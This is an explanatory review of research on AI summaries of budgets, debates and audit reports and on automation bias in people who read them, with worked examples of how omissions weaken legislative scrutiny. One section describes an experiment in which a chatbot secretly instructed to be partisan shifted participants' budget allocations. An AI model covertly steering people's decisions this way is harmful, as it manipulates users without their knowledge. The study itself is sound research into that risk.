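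The researchers then revised the summarising model's instructions, telling it to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning and to include caveats that change the interpretation. The flip rate for filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. For the agency's budget, a summary that followed these instructions might read, "Funding rises 5%, but this includes 30 million for flood forecasting, transferred from another ministry, and inflation is 3%."

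The original instructions may have made the problem look worse than it usually is. They required the most important facts and allowed only one per bullet point, so a caveat could be included only in place of a main fact. A committee researcher who just asks a chatbot for a summary wouldn't impose that rule. The improved instructions also specified what decision the reader would have to make. This is harder for a budget, because one member may be deciding whether to vote for it while another is looking for questions to ask the roads minister. Committee researchers could at least tell the tool which question a particular summary is for.

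Lee and colleagues' most careful method starts with two summaries of the same document, written by different models using the improved instructions. An AI agent then looks for points on which the summaries disagree, searches the original for the relevant passages and chooses the summary that those passages better support. The agent cannot edit the summaries, because in early trials its edits tended to make them worse.

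In one call, the defence company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. One summary listed Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and omitted a warning about older programmes, and the Google model predicted a large gain from it. The other summary, which the agent chose, kept both the warning and the uncertainty about Golden Dome, and it led the model to the same neutral decision as the full transcript.

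This method cut the flip rate for filings from the original 31.5% to 19.5%, a clear improvement, but the difference from 21.2% is small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from better instructions, which cost a parliament almost nothing to adopt. The full method is also inexpensive, at $9.07 to summarise all 300 filings, compared with $6.69 for the original summaries.

When the researchers allowed summaries of up to 40 bullet points, the probabilities moved less, but flips remained well above the rate for rereading. The choice of summarising model mattered more than length. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that any two led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some models tended to make the outlook seem better and others worse.

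Because of such differences, comparing two models gives a member a better check than asking one chatbot the same question ten times. If only one model's summary of the agency's budget mentions the transfer, the member knows to check it. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because both may have left out the same item. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since this experiment, and it is unclear whether those models would produce fewer flips.

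### Who gets heard in a summarised debate

A summary of a budget debate also has to show who said what. In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested whether AI summaries did this for 93 European Parliament debates containing 2,976 speeches. A model noted the issue, position, argument and proposal in each speech, then combined the notes into a summary of the debate. Another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's notes from the summary alone. If the two sets of notes differed a great deal, the summary had probably dropped the speaker's points or credited them to someone else.

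Of the four models tested, the two larger ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, represented early speakers more accurately in their summaries. The two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, did better with speakers near the end and left out many in the middle entirely. Newer models have replaced the larger two and may do better. If the bias persists, it would tend to help whoever the rules allow to speak first, often a minister in a budget debate.

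Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made the larger models' summaries more accurate on average, but did not reliably remove the effect of speaking order. It worked better to have them summarise all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately before combining them, which reduced the effect for all four models.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that, after allowing for speaking order, Claude's summaries represented speeches by The Left, a group of left-wing parties, more faithfully than those by other groups, especially the right-wing Identity and Democracy group. They could not explain the difference. A legislature that gives all its members the same tool would need to check for party bias, since even a small one would affect every summary.

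A later study looked at whether summaries preserve the balance of argument. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, took each numbered paragraph of a draft resolution and had a model find the arguments for and against it, both in the debate and in AI summaries of the debate. They then gave each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning that the arguments balance. In the simplest case, where n arguments support the paragraph, m oppose it and none responds to another, the method gives

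score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8ᵐ − 0.8ⁿ).

With three arguments on each side, the score is 0.5. A summary that keeps all three supporting arguments but only one opposing argument raises the score to about 0.64, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

A paragraph about continuing an EU programme to improve regulation scored 0.47 in the debate, which means slight opposition. In a summary by Claude Haiku, a small model, it scored 0.89 because the summary kept three arguments for the paragraph and only one against. The larger Claude Sonnet included far more of the opposition, and the paragraph scored 0.54. A standard measure of how closely a summary matches the meaning of its source gave every summary between 0.82 and 0.84, so it hardly distinguished the two models.

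The balance score probably exaggerates the distortion, because it depends on the number of arguments as well as their balance. With 50 arguments for a paragraph and 10 against, the score is about 0.55. A short summary with five for and one against has the same ratio but scores about 0.74.

The share of supporting arguments is a fairer comparison. It averaged 50% per paragraph in the debate on that resolution, compared with 65% in Haiku's summary and 52% in Sonnet's. Haiku, the smaller model, therefore seems to have dropped more of the opposing arguments, while Sonnet roughly kept the balance. This finding rests on two debates, and the model used to identify the arguments had matched human experts' judgements only 68% of the time in an earlier check.

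A finance committee that relied on a summary like Haiku's might think a spending proposal had broad support and use its limited hearing time for something else.

### Conclusions that become too broad

Audit reports often describe a sample. An auditor might write that a ministry paid late on 12 of the 40 contracts examined. A summary could turn this into "The ministry pays its contractors late", which leaves out the numbers and extends a finding about 40 past contracts to all its current contracts.

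Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether 4,900 AI summaries of scientific abstracts and articles contained broad conclusions more often than the originals did. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out quantities, used the present tense for a past result or recommended an action.

Results varied widely among the ten models. Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 than in the original texts. Claude models had the smallest increases. Data collection ended in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, but some of the most recent models in the study had the largest increases.

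Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries more likely to state a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries it wrote after a simple request and 80 of those it wrote after being told to avoid inaccuracies. Lee and colleagues' instructions may have worked better because they named the details to keep. A clerk using AI to summarise audit reports might likewise get better results from "give the sample size and the period for every finding" than from "be accurate", although nobody seems to have tested this.

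When Peters and Chin-Yee reduced randomness in some of the models by setting them to favour the most probable token as strongly as possible, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting, but a parliament that builds its own tool can.

Unlike most of this research, the study also included human summaries. Experts had summarised the same medical articles for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in theirs. The experts set a high standard because they were writing for a specialist publication. A committee researcher with an hour to summarise a 200-page audit might do worse.

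Some of the changes are harmless. A switch from "the treatment reduced pain" to "the treatment reduces pain" counts as broadening, even if later trials have confirmed the broader claim. Such changes are riskier in an audit summary, because a reader may take the broader finding as the auditor's own and use it to accuse an official. Adding a recommendation that the auditor never made is worse still.

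### Changes of tone and their effect on readers

Most of these experiments examined texts or used models as readers. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, also tested the effect on people. They first had models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the original than to the middle.

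The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so current tools may change the tone less often. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, breaks down the changes for four of the models. Most were to or from neutral, and no model turned more than about 4% of reviews from positive to negative or the reverse. Some of the apparent changes were probably labelling errors, since the labels matched customers' star ratings only 92% of the time in a separate check.

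UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 participants read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, although the university describes participants as 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary.

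The effect is large because Alessa and colleagues used only summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as they explained in a reply to peer reviewers. In the earlier version's breakdown, each of the four models did this to about 4% of product reviews. If other summaries had no effect on buyers, the average effect across all reviews would be about 1.3 percentage points (0.04 × 32). The experiment is good evidence that a summary with the wrong tone can change people's decisions, but it doesn't show that a typical summary does.

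One reviewer objected that a change of tone may be reasonable editing, and that without human summaries for comparison, nobody can know whether the models did worse than people would. The researchers accepted that their study did not settle this. Unlike the participants, legislators have party loyalties, and they often have more at stake. A government member may accept "one of this year's winners" as a description of the agency's budget, while an opposition member looks for the table of transfers.

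## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

A faulty summary does less harm if its reader notices the fault. Researchers have tested how often people notice wrong advice by asking them to assess teachers, check company figures, identify aircraft and tell real faces from fake ones. The results conflict, partly because the experiments compare different things.

### How to measure reliance

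Suppose two members each use an AI tool to check 20 statements about a budget. The tool's verdict is right for 16 and wrong for four.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Agreement with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Member B | 12 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Members A and B both agree with the tool 80% of the time, but A is right on all 20 statements and B is wrong on eight. An experiment that recorded only agreement would show no difference between them.

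B might also have made the same four mistakes without the tool, so an experiment needs a group that receives no advice. Suppose members judge 70% of statements correctly on their own, 85% when the tool is right and 45% when it is wrong. Right advice then adds 15 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 25. If the tool is right in a proportion p of cases, the average effect in percentage points is

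15p − 25(1 − p) = 40p − 25.

Members gain on average whenever the tool is right more than 62.5% of the time. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 11 points, although wrong advice still harms them a lot. Skitka's flight students similarly did better overall with the automated aid but worse when it failed.

Some experiments also give people the same advice from a human. If participants accept a wrong figure just as readily from an analyst, they are deferring to advisers in general. A parliament that wants to replace staff briefings with AI summaries needs this comparison. For a parliament whose members currently get no briefings, comparing AI advice with no advice is more useful.

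### Dutch citizens and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, compared algorithmic with human advice in three studies in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

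The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The researchers counted how many followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
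| Study 3: civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants. Together, the two studies could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, so a smaller bias towards the algorithm remains possible. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

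A scandal over childcare benefits probably influenced the civil servants. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to pick out high-risk applicants. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

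Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, because Moroccan-Dutch people often face negative stereotypes. Among citizens of Dutch descent in study 2, 12.3% followed the score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The difference is about a dozen people and is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

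Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought the scores were from consultants. In that group, 12.9% followed the score when the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch and 6.2% when the teacher was Dutch. Among participants who thought the scores were from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This contrast could be due to chance, but the study provides little evidence that people followed the algorithm selectively.

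The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score for 5.0% of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of Dutch teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also accept that the civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel with links to the government.

Most participants in these studies rejected a score that conflicted with other evidence, which is reassuring about one kind of over-reliance. But that evidence was next to the score, in a three-row table. A member who reads that an agency's funding rises 5% has to open the estimates to find the transfer that changes what the figure means. The studies therefore tested whether people ignore contrary information they have already seen, not whether they look for it.

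The tasks in these studies also had no correct answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, the large majority who followed the written evaluation may have been rejecting good advice. The experiment tested selective adherence with an ethnic stereotype, whereas a test in a legislature would more naturally vary whether a summary favours the member's own party.

### Checking figures in company reports

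Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set 2,784 Americans a task closer to the work of a committee researcher. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a statement, such as that a company's emissions from one category in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", and they had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Their analysis covers seven statements for each person, three right and four wrong. It separates two kinds of mistake:

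undercorrection = wrong statements accepted / all wrong statements

overcorrection = right statements rejected / all right statements.

Undercorrection is a commission error. Someone who accepts everything has 100% undercorrection and no overcorrection.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could not detect without understanding the rules for counting emissions.

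This low figure may not be due to automation bias. One of the AI's correct statements also required specialist knowledge of two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People who deferred to the AI would have accepted it. Many participants seem not to have understood the rules well enough to judge. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's statements, so it cannot separate the effect of relying on the AI from the difficulty of the task.

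Budget summaries can contain both kinds of error. A reader with the estimates open would probably notice "402 million" where the table has 420 million. It is harder to notice when a summary confuses commitments (the contracts a ministry may sign) with payments (the cash it will spend this year). Both figures appear in the budget, so a reader who only checks that the number is there will miss the error.

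Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a statement as wrong. They marked fewer statements as wrong than the other participants did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A parliament that asked its staff to write a correction for every fault they reported might therefore receive fewer reports, and could mistake this for an improvement in the tool.

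Beck and colleagues expected early experience to matter, so they began the task with three correct statements for some people and three wrong ones for others. This made no clear difference to how people judged the remaining seven. Some participants may not have noticed the early errors and so would have had no reason to become more suspicious.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong statements and were less accurate overall. The researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but sceptics might still differ in other ways, such as being more careful. AI enthusiasts are also likely to volunteer to test a parliament's new summarising tool, and this result suggests they may not be the best people to look for its mistakes.

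### Real and fake faces

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face was shown with a prediction, which participants thought came from either an AI system or other people. Half the predictions were wrong.

Participants agreed with an average of 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. However, people who ignored the guidance would also agree with right predictions more often, because they can judge many of the faces for themselves. The researchers' baseline is an earlier study in which people without guidance were right about 67% of the time. The table shows how often people with that accuracy would agree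 with the predictions by coincidence if they ignored the guidance.

| | Expected if people ignored the guidance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 26.8 of 40 | 30.3 of 40 |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 13.2 of 40 | 17.3 of 40 |

The guidance led people to agree with it on about four more faces in each row. It therefore seems to have influenced them about equally whether it was right or wrong, which does not suggest that they used it strategically. The gains from correct guidance and the losses from incorrect guidance cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 66%.

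The baseline is uncertain because it comes from different participants. The study's list of the chosen faces suggests that people in the earlier study judged those faces correctly slightly more than 70% of the time. If so, correct guidance helped less, and incorrect guidance did more harm, than the table suggests.

The guidance might have been worth having if it had been more accurate. Participants judged about 76% of faces correctly when the prediction was right and 57% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 74% of faces correctly (0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 57).

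As in the first two Dutch studies, the source of the advice made little difference. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 AI predictions and 46.9 of the human ones, and the gap could be due to chance. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones, but only in the group that received AI guidance.

Participants also described their own reliance inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, and those who said they had not used it agreed on 43.5. Because half the predictions were wrong, anyone who ignored the guidance would average 40, however good they were at the task. Even the participants who said they had not used it therefore seem to have relied on it a little. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask legislators whether AI influences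 them.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance fell steeply when an AI system gave wrong predictions in a different task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Pearson and colleagues also found that wrong predictions made people less accurate, but they interpreted their results more optimistically.

### West Point cadets and the public

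People who expect to use a tool in their job might treat its advice more carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis uses only the easier pictures, for which people could check the advice against a visual guide.

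Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials that Kahn and colleagues counted, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages look low partly because they also count trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The young members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

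West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain the results, though they accept that their study cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025, whereas the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, compared with 52% for the public, when guessing would give about 50%. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. People who can't do a task have good reason to follow advice, which makes them more likely to be misled when the advice is wrong.

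The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. The researchers count people as following advice only if they change their answer, so someone who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed seems to count as rejecting its advice. The number of trials supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. The study counts 516, so it almost certainly includes the cases where the AI agreed.

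The public sample comes from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was most common among people with a little background in AI, and it levelled off among those with the most. A member who has tried a chatbot a few times may therefore be more likely to over-rely on AI than a colleague who refuses to use one.

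### Whether legislators resemble experts

The cadets' results fit a pattern in earlier research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviews studies of AI tools for data analysis, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The studies that found it mostly tested online workers, or experts on tasks unlike their own jobs. Three that tested experts on realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four that found no automation bias also tested experts on such tasks.

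Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little reason to check advice carefully, because they earn more by finishing quickly. This is plausible, but the experts in these studies differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, so the review can't show which matters more. The review's counts are also slightly unreliable. One study appears twice in the list of nine, and the breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts too, so experience may reduce the bias without removing it.

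Legislators have the motivation that online workers lack, because reviewing the budget is part of their job and a mistake can embarrass them in public. Their knowledge is more uneven. A former finance minister with ten years on the budget committee may spot a mislabelled total straight away. But most members are generalists, and one who knows health policy well may have to vote the same afternoon on defence procurement, where they are closer to the novices in the experiments.

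*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites research in which people gave considerable weight to algorithmic advice, particularly when they were not experts in the subject. Members who know little about a programme have more to gain from a summary of it, but are also less able to tell when the summary is wrong.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend on AI more when a task involves many variables or requires them to make predictions. In the studies they cite, 12 variables counted as high complexity. A national budget has thousands of lines and rests on forecasts of growth, prices and tax revenue. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that people who are tired from searching through a lot of text or images may look only at what the AI has highlighted. In a budget, this would produce omission errors.

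Legislative staff fit the description of experts better than most members do. An analyst in a parliamentary budget office who checks AI summaries of the estimates is doing familiar work and knows what the documents normally contain. The review's findings therefore support having such staff do the checking, but they are less reassuring about a member who reads a summary alone ten minutes before a vote.

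### Experiments on politicians without AI

Experiments with elected politicians suggest that holding office does not make people better judges of information. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to several common biases. They were more likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to choose an option described as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on whether a question was worded in terms of gains or losses.

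This last bias is relevant to summaries. "The programme will reach 80% of schools" and "The programme will miss 20% of schools" contain the same information but may lead a member to different decisions. An AI model that tends to use one wording could influence the member without stating anything false. The experiments did not test this or measure how politicians respond to advice.

Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, studied how 954 Danish local politicians read performance data. Some saw figures on user satisfaction with a public and a private service provider and had to say which had performed better. The question had a correct answer, but politicians were more likely to get it wrong when it conflicted with their views on public and private provision. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this effect, but it made the politicians' prior views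 matter more.

If legislators treat AI summaries the same way, the danger is selective adherence rather than uniform trust. A longer summary with more figures might not help, because it gives members on every side more material to choose from.

No experiment appears to have tested how elected members respond to AI advice, whether on budgets or any other subject. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) uses Romanian legislation to test the models' reasoning, not members' reactions. Lolacher (2024), in *Research Year in Parliament 2024*, describes a project on whether members of parliament change their beliefs in response to expert knowledge, and why some follow experts while others follow public opinion. A similar project could present the same knowledge to some members as an AI summary and to others as a briefing from parliamentary staff.

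### Dividing a budget with a biased chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which lay people made a decision that resembles a legislator's. The 299 American participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each acted as a city mayor. They divided the city's remaining money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed their plan with a chatbot and then made a final allocation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to favour liberal views, favour conservative views or stay neutral, without telling the participants.

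Participants moved money towards the chatbot's preferences, even when these conflicted with their own party's. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed clearly from those in the neutral-chatbot group. Some smaller changes did not, such as the Democrats' cut to welfare.

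This result contrasts with the Danish study, in which prior views shaped how politicians read the evidence. One likely reason is that the participants here only played a mayor for a few minutes. They had made no promises to voters and had no colleagues to answer to, so they had nothing to lose by giving way. The chatbot could also answer objections, unlike a table of figures, and 48% of participants asked for its opinion on the allocation.

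Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. Participants who reported knowing more about AI moved slightly less, but that knowledge was not randomly assigned, so something else about them may explain the difference.

The experiment measures persuasion rather than automation bias in the strict sense, because there was no correct allocation and so participants could not follow wrong advice. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, with instructions designed to make it partisan, so the effect of a parliament's ordinary summarising tool could be much smaller. But the chatbot could shift participants' allocations between programmes without getting any figure wrong, so a test of factual accuracy might not detect this kind of influence.

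### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments made their own decisions, but in many parliaments members vote on the budget as their party tells them to. A misleading summary might therefore change nobody's vote, though it could still change which questions members ask, which amendments they draft and what they tell the press. It might also mislead the few people who set a party's position, and the whole party would then vote based on their mistake. An experiment that records only individual decisions would miss both effects.

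*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) notes that politicians rely heavily on experts to brief them, such as those at the Congressional Research Service. A researcher may therefore read an AI summary before it reaches a member. Suppose the researcher catches half the errors and the member catches half of those that remain, so that a quarter get through. If the member instead assumes that the researcher has checked everything, and so checks nothing, half the errors get through. None of the experiments above tested a chain of readers like this.

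**Public accountability.** Wrong answers usually had no consequences for participants, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that this may make people more willing to agree with AI. Legislators can lose their seats, but voters may not learn about a budget mistake until long after the vote, if at all. A member is more likely to be careful with a figure for a televised hearing than with the hundredth line of an appropriation bill.

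The experiments took minutes, but a member might use the same tool for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that people could defer to algorithms more as they use systems that perform well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Half of Pearson's predictions were wrong, as were four of the seven statements in Beck's analysis. Users of a summarising tool that is wrong only once in 50 budget lines may stop checking long before they reach the error.

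Removing a faulty tool may not undo its effects either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. They seem to have learned the AI's way of classifying images and applied it to new ones. A committee researcher who spends a year with a tool that omits transfers between ministries might likewise stop looking for them.

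## What reliance on summaries does to scrutiny of budgets and audit reports

A legislature scrutinises a budget mainly by asking questions about it, and members can ask only about things they know are there. An omission from a summary can do lasting damage, because amendments often result from questions and next year's committee works from this year's answers. No study appears to have traced these effects in a real legislature. The argument is based on how committees work and on experiments with investors, who also read long financial documents and then question the people in charge.

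### How one omission spreads through the budget process

Governments often promise to pay if something goes wrong, such as a company defaulting on a loan. Accountants call such a promise a contingent liability. It may cost nothing in the year the government makes it, so it can be missing from the spending totals and appear only in an annex.

The guarantee for the state airline's debts is a contingent liability. Suppose it covers 500 million, and the airline has a 20% chance of defaulting on all of it within five years. The expected cost is then 100 million.

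A member who reads the annex might ask the finance minister how likely a default is and whether the government has set money aside. If the answer is weak, the member can propose an amendment that caps the guarantee or charges the airline a fee for it. Even if the amendment fails, the minister's answer stays on the record, and a year later the committee can compare it with the airline's latest accounts.

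If a member's summary omits the airline guarantee, the member doesn't ask about it, the minister never has to give an estimate, and nobody drafts an amendment. A researcher who prepares for next year's hearing by reading this year's record finds no mention of the airline. The guarantee could go unquestioned through five budgets before the airline defaults.

One-off funding appears in the totals, but a summary can easily make it look permanent. Suppose hospitals received 1,000 million last year and will receive 1,040 million this year, of which 60 million comes from selling a building. "Hospital funding rises 4%" is accurate, but it leaves out that the 60 million is available only once. Without the sale, hospitals would receive 980 million, 2% less than last year. A member who read only the summary might welcome the increase without asking how the government plans to replace the money next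 year.

An optimistic revenue forecast affects the whole budget. Suppose revenue was 100 billion last year and the government expects it to grow by 3%, to 103 billion. The government plans to spend 106 billion, which leaves a deficit of 3 billion. If revenue grows by only 2%, as the parliamentary budget office expects, the deficit will be 4 billion, a third larger. Members whose summary gives the deficit without the growth assumption may spend the debate allocating revenue that the government never collects.

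The harm from such omissions depends on the legislature's powers. Parliaments on the British model can do little to amend a budget, so an omission may matter more because members fail to ask a question than because they fail to propose an amendment. People outside the legislature may also raise an omitted issue. A rival airline has good reason to complain about the guarantee, and hospital managers know which of their funds are temporary. But few outsiders have as strong a reason to check a growth forecast, which is partly why legislatures pay budget offices to do it.

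### What a committee can miss in an audit report

An audit report usually arrives after the government has spent the money, so relying on a summary mainly weakens hearings and follow-up. Much of the report's meaning is in its qualifications. An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts as a fair picture except for a stated problem, which is sometimes that the auditor could not get enough evidence. Reports may also list earlier recommendations that the ministry has not carried out.

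| In the audit report | In a poor summary | What the committee may fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are fair, except that the ministry overvalued its buildings by 200 million | "The accounts give a fair picture" | Ask who valued the buildings and when the ministry will correct the figure |
| The ministry could not produce records for 80 million of emergency purchases | "The auditor found no irregular purchases" | Question the officials who should have kept the records |
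| The ministry has carried out 30 of 40 recommendations, but not the payroll checks requested in four successive reports | "The ministry has implemented 75% of recommendations" | Set a deadline for the payroll checks and recall officials who miss it |

A summary can also exaggerate the problem with the emergency purchases. Missing records do not prove that anyone misused the 80 million, but a member who reads "80 million unaccounted for" might accuse an official of theft. Both versions obscure whether the auditor checked and found nothing wrong or was unable to check.

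The 75% figure gives every recommendation equal weight. A ministry has reason to carry out the cheap and easy ones first, so the rest may matter most. Audit institutions cannot enforce their recommendations, so if the committee holds its hearing on a different report, the ministry can ignore the payroll checks for a fifth year.

A committee that relies on a summary of an audit report has some protection that it lacks with a budget, because auditors have no programme to defend and can often brief members in person. A summarisation tool is also likely to keep a qualification that has its own heading on the first page, though it is less likely to keep one in the middle of a chapter.

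### Ten members and one summary

A committee can pursue a problem if only one of its members notices it. Suppose ten members read the budget separately, and each has a 30% chance of spotting the airline guarantee. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, so

chance that someone spots it = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If all ten read only the same summary, and it omits the guarantee, the chance falls almost to zero.

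The 97% figure assumes that members are independent, meaning that whether one spots the guarantee doesn't affect the others' chances. Real committees are less independent than this, because members of the same party share briefings and most members may skip the same annexes. If the ten members amount to only three independent readers, the chance that at least one spots the guarantee is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all ten relied on a finance ministry overview that left it out, the chance was already close to zero before they had AI.

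The near-zero figure is also a worst case, since a summary may well include the guarantee. Suppose a summary includes any given problem 60% of the time and, when it does, a member who reads it notices the problem 90% of the time.

| How the ten members read | Chance that a given member notices | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| The full budget, independently | 30% | 97% |
| One shared summary | 54% | 60% |
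| Summaries from two tools, five members each | 54% | 84% |

With one shared summary, each member is better informed (0.6 × 0.9 = 54%), but the committee as a whole is more likely to miss the problem. A survey of members would not reveal this, because they would correctly say that the tool had helped them.

The shared summary does help a committee whose members read very little. If each member has only a 5% chance of spotting the guarantee alone, the committee's chance is about 40%, and the summary raises it to 60%. In this example, the summary helps only if each member's chance is below about 9%. A parliament therefore needs to know how carefully its members already read before it can judge whether a shared tool weakens scrutiny.

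The 84% for two tools optimistically assumes that their omissions are unrelated, but different models may well drop the same context. It may be safer to have two of the ten members read the original while the other eight use one summary. Someone would then notice the problem about 80% of the time, even if each of the two readers has only the usual 30% chance of noticing it.

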